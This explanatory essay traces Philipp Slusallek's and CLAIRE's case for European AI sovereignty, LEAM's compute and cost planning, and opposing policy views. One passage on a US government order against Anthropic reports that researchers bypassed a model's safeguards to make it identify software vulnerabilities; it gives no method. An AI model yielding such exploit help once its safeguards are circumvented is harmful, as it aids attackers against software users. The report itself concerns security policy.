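# Philipp Slusallek on European technological sovereignty and dependence on US AI firms

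## Who Philipp Slusallek is and what he has said about dependence

Philipp Slusallek, born in 1963, is a German computer scientist and professor of computer graphics at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. He studied physics in Frankfurt and Tübingen and took his doctorate in computer graphics at Erlangen in 1995. He worked at NVIDIA Research and Stanford University, among other places, before becoming a professor at Saarland in 1999. Since 2008 he has also been a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a large non-profit contract research institute, where he heads the department for Agents and Simulated Reality. In 2018 he launched CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, with Holger Hoos, then at Leiden University, and Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University. CLAIRE is a network of AI researchers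 that campaigns for large public investment in European AI. It opened its first office at DFKI Saarbrücken in April 2019 and lists Slusallek as vice-chair of its board and director of strategy.

The campaign came to argue that Europe relies on AI from a few foreign companies and should fund its own. Slusallek's individual remarks on this are few and short. The fullest versions of the argument appear in texts he co-wrote or that CLAIRE and DFKI issued as organisations, and he may not agree with every line of them.

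### The terms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run such a model, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A country can have excellent AI researchers and still be unable to build a leading foundation model because nobody there has enough compute.

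Technological sovereignty is harder to define. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, quotes a usable definition from Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom. He considers a country digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide independently where to buy the ones it does not develop. Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus (2026), in *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*, put more emphasis on self-reliance. Their definition includes the ability of state, business and society to develop and use key digital technologies and critical infrastructure themselves.

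Neither definition requires a country to make everything at home. A country whose hospitals run American models can still be sovereign in Rohleder's sense, provided it has real capabilities of its own and the hospitals could actually switch to another supplier. Kaufmann reports that in mid-June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its most capable models, and that Anthropic said it would comply.

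### 2018 to 2021: talent, money and a "CERN for AI"

Before CLAIRE existed, Slusallek was publicly asking whether Europe needed a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory that European states run jointly near Geneva. The question is the subtitle of his slides *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, apparently from February 2018, although much of the talk's outline concerns DFKI and autonomous driving.

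CLAIRE responded on 18 June 2018 with an appeal that 600 AI experts signed. Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek set out the plan in *A European Vision for AI*. They warned mainly of an economic danger, that Europe lags far behind its competitors in AI investment and is losing talent to universities and companies elsewhere. They listed rivals' spending and plans without accusing anyone, citing American private investment and a US government plan of 2016, Canadian funding for deep learning, and China's declared aim of AI supremacy by 2030. For cultural reasons, they also wanted research that serves "European values" and augments people's abilities instead of replacing them.

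Their proposal was fairly concrete about structure but did not include a cost. Selected laboratories across Europe would become centres of excellence, and a new central hub would offer a large data and computer centre, robotics laboratories and test facilities. The hub would have technical support staff but no permanent researchers; scientists would visit for limited periods. Its infrastructure had to support research "that can compete at the level of large private entities". The plan covered every branch of AI, including logical reasoning, planning and robotics, without giving special priority to large language models, the kind of foundation model behind chatbots. Hoos and colleagues also wanted European researchers to write an "AI manifesto" on the limits of responsible use, modelled on the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955.

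Slusallek's statements from the launch are milder than the plan. The European Commission had just published initial plans to fund AI with about 20 billion euros. In DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, he calls that investment "enormously important for Europe", asks for it to fund research excellence in all areas of AI and all parts of the continent, and praises CERN as a model because coordination gives scattered laboratories more leverage. Irgens is sharper in the same press release, warning that intelligent machines might "establish dominance in any imaginable area" and asking whether European industry should deploy technology from elsewhere or AI made in Europe.

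The tone had hardened by September, when DFKI issued a press release after a CLAIRE symposium in Brussels. *CLAIRE* (2018) said that European AI was at a crossroads because of the enormous sums the United States and China were investing, and warned that if Europe did not shape its own future, someone else would. The participants demanded a central facility with "Google-scale" infrastructure. The press release is an organisation's statement, though Slusallek was one of three organisers and the press contact. He expressed similar aims himself in a *South China Morning Post* article ten days later. According to the extract in CLAIRE's *Media Coverage*, he told the newspaper that a main goal was to nurture AI talent and keep it in Europe, and that research centres with Google-scale computing power and data centres could do this.

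He raised the hub again in February 2020, when the Commission published a white paper on AI that called for a "lighthouse" research centre. In DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research* (2020), Slusallek says that the idea had been a key element of CLAIRE's vision from the start, and that the centre would draw top researchers from around the world and become "a widely visible symbol for European excellence". He does not warn of dependence on foreign suppliers in any of the quotations from 2018 and 2020, and he mentions Google only as a measure of size. His case at this point was about research. He argued that Europe had good people and would lose them without shared facilities.

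Slusallek raised a different concern in 2021, the year he also backed LEAM, a German initiative for large European AI models. In *Trusted AI in Deutschland* (Slusallek, 2021), he argues that AI systems "literally build themselves" through learning, and so come with no guarantee of what they have learned or how well they will perform, and no explanation that a human could follow. This concern applies to AI from any country, but it bears on dependence because CLAIRE and DFKI later used the word "trustworthy" to distinguish a European model from an American one.

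### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, foundation models became major news and German media sought local experts. No interview with Slusallek from the following months has been found, so his immediate reaction to ChatGPT is unknown. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Press Review Archive* lists fifteen headlines from February to May 2023, including one for an interview with Kevin Baum about the dangers of AI, and none names Slusallek. This is weak evidence, because headlines don't always name the expert. One from 12 May mentions only a "Saarbrücken researcher" who will explain how dangerous AI can become.

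His name next appears on CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe*, subtitled "boost it or lose it" and dated 26 June 2023. Hoos and Irgens prepared it on behalf of CLAIRE, with contributions from Slusallek, Emanuela Girardi, Fredrik Heintz, Alexa Kodde and Josef Urban. Slusallek's role was secondary, and nothing shows which passages he wrote.

In 2018 the fear was that Europe would fall behind in research. Five years later, CLAIRE's central charge was that growing dependence on AI from elsewhere was eroding Europe's "economic, strategic and cultural sovereignty". The cultural part rests on the claim that AI, unlike electricity or the internet, deeply incorporates a society's values, so whoever builds the tools also passes on values to hospitals, schools and public services. The strategic part rests on the growing use of AI in cybersecurity and defence. For the economic part, CLAIRE asserted that technological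 dependence "quickly and necessarily leads to economic and geopolitical dependence", but it gave no market shares, prices or examples of a supplier cutting off a customer to support a word as strong as "necessarily".

The statement blames "a small set of major companies based outside of Europe" that work mostly for short-term profit. It names no product except ChatGPT and does not accuse the United States or China as countries. CLAIRE was much harder on the EU. It called EU investment in AI mostly a failure, which it attributed to a mistaken belief that many modest grants, if coordinated, would add up to something large. It said that leadership in generative AI, which produces text or images, needed unified computing infrastructure on a scale that did not exist in Europe's public or private sector.

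CLAIRE's statement compared AI to the sequencing of the human genome. In the 1990s the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the genome for profit, and a large public effort under American leadership made sure that the knowledge was also available to public research and to industry at large. CLAIRE wanted the same for AI, so it again called for a CERN for AI, meaning publicly owned and operated infrastructure. It also asked for long-term money for existing research networks, immediate funding for language processing and generative AI, grants for individual researchers, and stronger leadership on AI inside the Commission. The statement gave no figures for these proposals.

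*Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by CLAIRE and euRobotics dated 7 November 2023, proposed roughly 100 billion euros of public money between 2024 and 2029. euRobotics is an association of European robotics companies and researchers. The two associations put the annual sum, about 16.7 billion euros, at a tenth of the EU budget and twelve times the budget of CERN. They did not break the total down into chips, buildings and salaries, so it is hard to judge whether it was too much or too little.

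The goal was to give European citizens, companies and public bodies "trustworthy European alternatives" to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade. That fits the idea of sovereignty as free choice among suppliers. Another aim, to bring critical technology and infrastructure under European democratic control, goes further towards ownership. CLAIRE and euRobotics warned of lasting technological and economic dependence, with a loss of market share and strategic sovereignty. They considered the problem worst in healthcare, education and law enforcement, where they saw European values as markedly different from those of the United States or China. They held a few large technology companies responsible for the direction of generative AI, and mentioned ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology. But they were willing to invite Canada, Japan and "possibly the United States" to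 join, so they evidently did not plan to cut ties with America.

Slusallek does not appear to have signed the "moonshot" proposal, which carries the names of CLAIRE and euRobotics but no individual signatures. In AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI "moonshot" proposal* (2023), Hoos, chair of CLAIRE's board, and Bernd Liepert, president of euRobotics, speak for it. Slusallek is unlikely to object to the proposal, since he co-founded CLAIRE and it is built around his own CERN for AI. But the 100 billion euro figure is from the two associations, not from him.

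### 2025 and 2026

The same caution applies to DFKI's *AI Action Summit*, an article on the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. DFKI presents Slusallek as one of four experts, with Antonio Krüger, Andreas Dengel and Kristian Kersting, and attributes no sentence to any of them individually. CLAIRE and euRobotics had ended their moonshot proposal with a "wakeup call". When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, DFKI wrote that Europe had heard the call.

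DFKI said less about dangers than CLAIRE had in 2023. It mentioned the need for technological independence and contrasted Europe with a largely unregulated United States and a centralised China, but didn't blame a particular company. It made familiar requests for close cooperation between industry, science and politics, and for support for the planned AI gigafactories, very large AI computing centres with EU backing. It added a request for a common European standard for trustworthy AI, with testing and certification.

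The technical argument was newer. DFKI maintained that generative models have fundamental limitations that scaling them up will not remove, and that Europe should build "neuro-explicit" systems. These combine a neural network, which learns patterns from large amounts of data, with explicit knowledge and rules of logical inference, so that people can check how the system reached a decision. DFKI cited no study for the claim about scaling. If the claim is right, Europe could compete without matching American compute, but otherwise a bet on a different design could leave Europe further behind. The neuro-explicit approach is close to Slusallek's own research, which he describes on the website of CERTAIN, a DFKI-led initiative for trusted AI, as hybrid modelling that integrates "mechanistic knowledge into neural architectures".

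CERTAIN also continued to raise the earlier proposal for a "CERN for AI". DFKI announced discussions of it, and of European standards and certification, for its stand at the 2025 Hannover Messe trade fair, and listed a contact in Slusallek's department. The exhibition notice shows that he and his colleagues still supported the idea, though it does not quote him.

In 2026 Slusallek's colleagues spoke on the subject instead of him. When Deutsche Welle asked in June how Europe could become a genuine alternative to the United States, DFKI called for more growth capital, massive investment in data centres, energy and chips, a less fragmented single market, and stronger demand from European customers. The DFKI staff Kaufmann names are Lennart Kuhn and the spokesman Andreas Schepers. Kuhn thought it beside the point whether the French company Mistral could overtake the Americans in the short term,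 and put more weight on control over data and infrastructure. In February Slusallek's two co-founders, Hoos and Irgens, had renewed the call for a single research centre on the CERN model, and CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) credits that viewpoint to them alone. DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* does name Slusallek, as a member of the institute's team in SOOFI, a publicly funded German project that trains open foundation models.

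## The case for European models and the views against it

Slusallek's own remarks are too short to add up to a full argument, but the texts of CLAIRE and DFKI supply the missing parts. Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Foundation models will underlie much of the economy.
2. Whoever controls the models can set their price, decide who gets access and choose which values go into them.
3. Europe has few models of its own, mainly because it lacks compute and spreads its effort over many small projects.
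4. European governments should therefore pay to build them.

The first premise is the least controversial. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Private European companies might build the models without public money, Europeans might get by with models that foreign developers give away, or a public project might fail.

### Hoos's call for a public model

Holger Hoos, who founded CLAIRE with Slusallek and Irgens, has tried to fill these gaps. In Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024), Hoos, by then a professor at RWTH Aachen University, calls for the EU to mount its own Manhattan Project for AI. He doubts that Mistral or the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha will ever have the resources to compete with the American technology giants, so he wants a publicly built model on which European companies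 can develop products.

Hoos's plan is more specific than CLAIRE's statements. Scientists from across the EU would leave their normal jobs for a few years and work at a single site, with no teaching or other research. A new organisation, led by scientists instead of Commission officials, would run the project. Hoos estimates the cost at "small billions" of euros, including salaries and new computing infrastructure, and complains that people in the Commission think two or three ordinary research grants would be enough. The model would be open source and multilingual, and would handle pictures and video as well as text. He expects good results from a smaller, carefully curated data set, and cites the German translation company DeepL, which he thinks keeps up with Google Translate because its data are better.

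Science|Business recalls earlier European efforts such as Quaero, a Franco-German attempt to rival Google Search, and Gaia-X, a long-delayed data infrastructure. Hoos responds with the examples of Airbus, CERN and the Apollo programme. Airbus is the most useful comparison because it sells to customers who could buy from an American rival. But an aircraft design can stay on sale for decades, while a foundation model may be out of date within a year, so a public project would have to keep spending. There is also a risk that everyone involved will add requirements until the project becomes unworkable, and Hoos's own list is already long.

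He was right about Aleph Alpha. Its foundation model failed to impress and the company turned to customised applications, according to DW's *German AI on the cutting edge, but commercially at a loss* (2025). Mistral fits his argument less well. Kaufmann reports that it secured about 1.7 billion euros in September 2025, so private investors supplied roughly the sum he wanted from the public. That weakens the case for public money, but it also casts doubt on "small billions" as the price of catching up. The deal valued Mistral at nearly 12 billion euros, while eight months later investors valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

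### Three rival views

Björn Ommer, a professor of AI at LMU Munich, thinks German companies will find their opportunities "outside of foundation models". He told DW that AI applications for medicine, customer communication and specialised industries could be profitable. DW calls him the mastermind behind Black Forest Labs, a German startup with a successful image generator.

Kristian Kersting, a professor at TU Darmstadt and Slusallek's colleague at DFKI, makes a similar argument in the interview *We are at the very forefront of research* (Lüber, 2025). He says companies increasingly want very specific solutions, such as automatic replies to customers or checks on forms, and that smaller systems can often match a large one if developers divide the task into parts. He also thinks Europe has valuable industrial data and is learning faster than the United States or China to turn AI into applications.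 His evidence for the last claim is a handful of successful companies, including Aleph Alpha, in which he is a seed investor.

Neither man rejects foundation models. Kersting says that a digital simulation of a human cell would need a large one, and that Europe lacks efficient infrastructure even for training small ones. Ommer wants Europe to keep working on them in case foreign suppliers restrict access, but without trying to build the best one. The dispute is about where most of the money should go. Applications usually need a base model, so specialisation is safe only while someone is willing to supply one.

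Julia Christina Hess of the think tank interface and Felix Sieker of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, challenge the third premise, about compute, more directly. In *Built for Purpose?*, Hess and Sieker (2025) count 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by October 2025. American labs trained 28 of them and Europe had two, both from Mistral. They attribute Europe's position to shortages of talent and compute and to legal limits on data, and they think the European Commission has focused too narrowly on compute. They cite a survey in which 57% of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, compared with 16% in Britain, France and Germany combined.

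Hess and Sieker worry mainly about whether there will be enough demand for gigafactories. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about three months on an estimated 20,000 to 24,000 Nvidia chips. They cite a calculation that 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, the minimum for a planned EU gigafactory, could do the same job in four days. Newer models need much more computing power, as the amount used to train leading models has grown about 4.4-fold a year. But a gigafactory needs enough work to run all year, and only leading AI labs have that much. Because Mistral is Europe's only such lab, Hess and Sieker propose that gigafactories serve many smaller customers and offer them support as well as chips.

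An anecdote from Katharina Morik, a retired AI researcher, lends some support to the worry about demand. She told DW that German companies would not pay for the services of RapidMiner, a data analytics firm that grew out of research in Dortmund, because they expected to get them for free.

This is a good objection to building a computing centre and hoping that users turn up. It is weaker against Hoos's plan, in which the public lab would itself be the large customer. Hoos's difficulty is hiring, because he admits that the project would struggle to match American salaries. He hopes that enough people care about other things, and points out that his own doctoral students could be earning far more at an American company. That is encouraging, but it hardly shows that senior engineers would come.

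*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, questions the goal of AI sovereignty itself. AI depends on many layers, from minerals and energy to chips, data, models and skilled people, and a few suppliers dominate some of them. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control every layer, and that trying may waste public money on systems few people use. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government would list its dependencies layer by layer, fix those it can afford to fix, buy from several suppliers, and insist on technical standards that make switching easy. This conclusion suits Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which give money to both institutions. That doesn't make it wrong, and both institutions say that donors did not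 influence the findings.

It also conflicts less with Slusallek's side than it appears to. CLAIRE never asked Europe to make everything at home or to work without foreign partners. The open question is whether dependence on foreign large models is worth fixing. Tanner and colleagues see a way forward for Germany in using AI in manufacturing, even without a dominant model developer, a view close to Ommer and Kersting's.

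### Could access be cut off?

The US government has already ordered an American AI company to cut off foreign users once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a frontier model (one of the most capable foundation models in the world). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter cited national security without giving specific details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce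 Department.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. Some American users got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved access on 26 June for a group that Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

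The immediate harm to Europe was probably small. The models had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Nothing suggests that Washington was targeting Europe. But every European customer lost a leading product on the same day because of a single letter, and when access began to return, American organisations got it first. Anthropic has since promised the US government expanded early access to test important new models before release. Bove notes that the government could step in again.

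The part of the second premise about access is true, but governments can cut off access as well as companies. CLAIRE's 2023 statement blamed a few companies that chase short-term profit, and Ommer had also worried about how "the big tech companies" would behave. In June, however, a government stopped the company from selling even though it wanted to continue, and a contract with a friendly supplier offers little protection against that. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned at Germany's Digital Summit in November that European firms could soon lose the leading American and Chinese models if governments come to treat AI as a weapon of war. Mensch has a commercial interest in this warning because Mistral sells an alternative to those models.

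### Do downloadable models remove the danger?

Open-weight models remove a good part of Europe's dependence on US AI firms. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines, and no foreign government can switch off a copy already in a European data centre. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, which is close enough for many purposes. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities that had alarmed Washington, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same ones as Fable 5.

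Downloadable models also weaken the claims about price and values. A supplier can't charge customers who don't need the very best model much more than it costs to run a free one. And a country that wants a model to suit its own languages and culture can get one fairly cheaply. Tanner and colleagues report that Singapore started its SEA-LION project, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, with about 52 million dollars. SEA-LION doesn't try to rival frontier models, and it doesn't need to in order to suit local languages and culture.

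Relying on open-weight models is risky because a developer or its government can stop the release of new versions at any time. Agora Strategy's *Dependence by Design*, a consultancy briefing, reports that China is weighing limits on access to its critical technologies. If such limits reached open-weight models, Europe could keep the copies it already had but could not count on new versions.

Europe would also still need compute to run the models it downloads. Hess and Sieker point out that the cost of running a model recurs and can become the largest expense. Slusallek's concern from 2021, that nobody can guarantee what a learning system has learned, applies especially to a model whose training the user never saw. On balance, open-weight models make a European frontier model less urgent, but much of the case for European data centres remains, as does the case for keeping a team that could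 train a model if open-weight models were no longer available.

### European models on American chips

That team would almost certainly work on chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. Even Deutsche Telekom's AI cloud in Munich, which the company advertises as sovereign infrastructure for German industry, uses up to 10,000 Nvidia chips and several layers of Nvidia software (Deutsche Telekom, 2025).

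At an investment summit in Berlin on 19 October 2026, two German ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants, as ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) reports. According to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), about a dozen German companies are expected to take part, including Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs. The partners have not published the finances, but Realtid's *Tyskland satsar på AI med Nvidia* (2026) cites a report in *Handelsblatt* that the German state is ready to contribute hundreds of millions of euros.

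The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comment for journalists, had asked five researchers about the plan in advance, including Hoos and Ommer. According to the centre's summary in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), they considered the cooperation sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software, and saw Europe's best chance of catching up in specific applications. If the summary is fair to all five, Hoos and Ommer now agree more than their earlier statements suggest.

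Training a European model, even on Nvidia chips, makes Europe less vulnerable to a cut-off like the one in June. A lab that has trained a model and keeps the parameters at home can go on using them, and the chips in its data centre, whatever the US government decides. It would still need new chips and software updates, so an embargo would hurt over months and years instead of overnight. China is the closest test case. Hess and Sieker describe how US export controls left Chinese labs badly short of compute, and how the labs still produced very capable models by training more efficiently. Europe would probably cope less well, because China designs its own AI chips and has more researchers.

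Switching suppliers wouldn't help much, as the main alternatives to Nvidia also come from American companies. Europe does have some bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines for the Taiwanese factories that produce the chips. Tanner and colleagues want governments to manage roughly this kind of mutual dependence.

The Nvidia agreement is harder to judge. In *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung*, Hintze finds it still open who will own the models, how the partners will divide the money and which promises are binding. Ownership matters most because the partners plan to use German data and expertise, and Kersting counts industrial data as Europe's advantage. German companies will gain some independence if they own models that they can run anywhere, but if the models are tied to Nvidia's products, Germany will have paid to become more reliant on one supplier.

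### Scaling and formal reasoning

At the time of the Paris summit, DFKI claimed that scaling has fundamental limits and that Europe should add formal reasoning. This approach offered a way around the shortage of chips. Hoos had made much the same argument to Science|Business a year earlier. He thought language models were too error-prone for all but trivial programming and doubted that they could easily be trained to do better.

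Later developments count against that judgement. By June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

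One would expect a fundamental limit of generative models to show in a long chain of exact reasoning, so the proof is strong evidence against the first half of DFKI's claim, at least as a claim about what such models can achieve. It is weaker evidence about scaling itself, because one can't tell from the proof alone how much of the success came from a bigger model and how much from better training methods. Zvi Mowshowitz also reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. And a model that can prove theorems may still make careless mistakes in work that no computer can check.

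The second half is better supported. No person could have read 17 million lines in a day, and without a formal checker mathematicians might have argued about the proof for years. So pairing a generative model with strict logic clearly works. But the logic was outside the model, in Lean, a free tool that researchers anywhere can use, and the model remained as opaque as before. DFKI had hoped for systems that let people check how a decision was made, whereas Lean checks only the finished proof.

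This weakens the case that Europe could compete through a different design. Europeans already have Lean but lack a model as strong as Claude, which favours Hoos's large public project over a cheaper alternative. A different design might still work in fields where general-purpose models have no ready-made checker. Nobody can define a correct diagnosis in Lean, but engineers know the physics of a robot arm or a pump, and a system with that knowledge built in could prevent some dangerous errors. Slusallek's research on hybrid models points towards such systems. They would give Europe a useful speciality in industrial AI, which is close to what Ommer and Kersting recommend.

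## The LEAM plan and Slusallek's part in it

Three years before Hoos called for a European Manhattan Project, the German AI industry started LEAM (Large European AI Models), an initiative with a similar aim. Slusallek was one of its early supporters. LEAM was smaller than the project Hoos wanted, but its planners worked out what they would need in much more detail.

### How LEAM began

The KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, presented LEAM on 30 June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, at a forum of AI associations from eight European countries. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in the summer of 2020, prompted the initiative. In the launch statement (KI Bundesverband, 2021), the association's president, Jörg Bienert, warns that American and Chinese models might soon replace other AI products and leave Europe dependent on them. The initiative demanded large training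 data sets that comply with European data protection rules, support for research, a very large computing infrastructure, an organisation to keep improving the models, open-source release, and methods for checking models against European values.

Slusallek's name appears a few months later in the KI Bundesverband's *Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf* (2021). This statement of 5 October followed a workshop in Berlin and was aimed at the parties then holding talks on a new German government. Its central demand was shared, energy-efficient AI compute for scientists, industry and start-ups. It ends with a list of 17 people, including Kersting, Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, and Slusallek, whose affiliation is given as "DFKI & CLAIRE". The list doesn't separate workshop participants from supporters, so it is unclear whether Slusallek attended.

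Bienert led LEAM, and both statements call him its initiator. He is the only person quoted in the October statement, where he complains that American and especially Chinese providers have no interest in European values, languages or ideas of data protection. His complaint is harsher than Slusallek's known remarks, and it would be unfair to attribute it to Slusallek just because he backed LEAM. A Bundestag document describes LEAM as a loose grouping of people from science, business and society, so a supporter probably had no formal duties.

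Forty representatives of these groups wrote a concept paper, published in June 2022. They wanted a dedicated AI data centre and a separate organisation to make the models available to industry, researchers and government, according to *Why We Need a High-Performance AI Data Centre in Europe* (2022), a summary by eco, the German internet industry association. The economics ministry then commissioned a feasibility study, which the KI Bundesverband (2023) released on 24 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out.

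KI Bundesverband managed the study *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* and worked with eight partners, including DFKI, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and two law firms. Nothing found so far ties Slusallek personally to the concept paper or the study. DFKI's involvement is weak evidence of his own, because the institute is large and many of its scientists work on language technology. The association's 2025 paper on computing centres had four DFKI researchers among its authors, but not Slusallek. His documented part in LEAM is therefore limited to his support in October 2021.

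### The evidence of need

The KI Bundesverband and its partners counted 125 foundation models published since 2017, after filtering an existing data set and adding recent models. American organisations had produced 73% of them, Chinese organisations 15%, and the rest of the world 12%. The only German model in their charts was Luminous, from Aleph Alpha. Companies had built 86% of the models, and those from universities and volunteer communities came out more than a year after the industrial originals.

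The team also sorted the models by originality, since a count like this doesn't distinguish copies from breakthroughs. All the breakthroughs came from the United States and China. Most models from elsewhere copied the design of the GPT-3 family, sometimes with more data in a local language. The team thought copying had some value because it builds skills, but they expected it to get easier without special help. They were more worried about the next generation of models, which would need far more compute.

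To find out what German businesses wanted, the team sent a questionnaire to 373 members of the KI Bundesverband and 25 contacts of Merantix Momentum, an AI company that worked on the study. Seventy-one (18%) replied. Nine in ten of these firms had fewer than 100 employees, and most were in information technology. About two thirds used foundation models or planned to.

The association asked mostly its own members about a project it was promoting, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so this was not a neutral sample of German business. Among the other third of firms, about 58% said they would need lower costs before using foundation models, and the same share named open-source models and better access to data. Only 38% mentioned a lack of computing infrastructure and 25% a lack of European models. These percentages fit a group of 24 firms, in which 25%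 would be six.

The interviews with large companies are more informative. The team spoke to 29 people, mostly heads of AI or data at firms such as Allianz, BMW, SAP and Siemens. These companies wanted to adapt existing foundation models to their own work, not build new ones. But the best models were available only through the provider's online interface, so the companies would have had to send patient records or machine data outside Europe.

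The team also interviewed 21 experts from German research between October and December 2022, and surveyed another 21 leading AI researchers. They considered Germany competitive in skills, creativity and training, but behind the United States and China in data, hardware and funding. They complained about complicated applications and long waits for computing time. The team accepted that Europe also had problems with expertise and data, which is close to Hess and Sieker's later view, but it concentrated on infrastructure.

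### From raw data to a usable model

The plan had two parts, a computing centre and a service organisation to run it. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Specialists collect text and other data, clean them and check them against data protection rules.
2. They train large models on the centre's chips, starting with language models that cover many European languages.
3. They release the models as open source.
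4. Companies, start-ups and researchers adapt the models with their own data and build products on them, with technical help from the centre.

Step 2 accounts for most of the expense. Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. The KI Bundesverband and its partners estimated from public information about GPT-3 that training would require 560 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,480 GPUs. One training run would take 694 hours, and they allowed for four runs, or 115 days in total.

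The GPUs would fill 140 racks, take up about 345 to 525 square metres of floor and draw about 4 megawatts. They would need liquid cooling, because air cannot carry away that much heat from such a small space. In the study's classification, the largest cloud companies' data centres start at 100 megawatts, so LEAM's would be small by comparison, though unusual in its purpose.

Germany had no comparable machine for AI. OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project to train a German-led language model, was using about 320 GPUs on a supercomputer in Jülich. The supercomputing centre in Stuttgart could offer at most 192 GPUs at once, and a single LEAM run would have taken 675 days on them. Both machines also had to serve other scientists. In Jülich, researchers applied for time twice a year, and a calculation could normally run for at most 24 hours.

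The study team thought most of the necessary software was already available for free. Finding people would be harder, because the centre would need machine learning specialists, data engineers, software developers and system administrators who could work together, and German employers were already struggling to fill IT jobs.

This permanent team is the clearest difference from CLAIRE's original "CERN for AI". The study team agreed that European researchers urgently needed shared infrastructure, but found the comparison with CERN partly misleading. Physicists book time at CERN for a few very large experiments, while AI laboratories use their computers almost continuously, changing a model slightly, testing it and trying again. In 2018 Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek had wanted a hub with visiting scientists and no permanent researchers, which would suit physics better than foundation models. LEAM's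 design was better because people learn to train large models largely by doing it repeatedly. In 2024 Hoos proposed something closer to LEAM's design, with scientists leaving their jobs for several years.

### The cost and who would pay

The Decoder's *German initiative aims to build a European AI infrastructure* reports that the study estimated the investment at 350 to 400 million euros. That is less than a quarter of what Mistral raised in September 2025 and about 0.4 percent of the 100 billion euros that CLAIRE and euRobotics requested ten months after the study. Electricity would be an additional yearly cost. At a constant 4 megawatts, the computers would use about 35 gigawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling.

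Renting GPUs in Stuttgart for the training would apparently have cost about 30 million euros. The KI Bundesverband and its partners put the price at about 1.26 million, which would make LEAM look far too expensive. But four runs of 694 hours on 560 servers come to about 1.55 million server-hours, and Stuttgart charges 19.50 euros per server-hour. The team seems to have counted the hours for which Stuttgart's 24 AI servers would be running and forgotten to multiply by 24.

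Even the corrected price is less than a tenth of the cost of building the centre, so LEAM would have made financial sense only if it had stayed busy for years. Hess and Sieker see the same difficulty, on a larger scale, with gigafactories. Renting was difficult because nobody in Europe could supply about 4,500 of the newest GPUs in one place. The study team thought cloud companies would probably build the capacity in return for a long contract, but expected this to cost more than the alternatives. They also worried that smaller German firms would not trust an American provider with their data.

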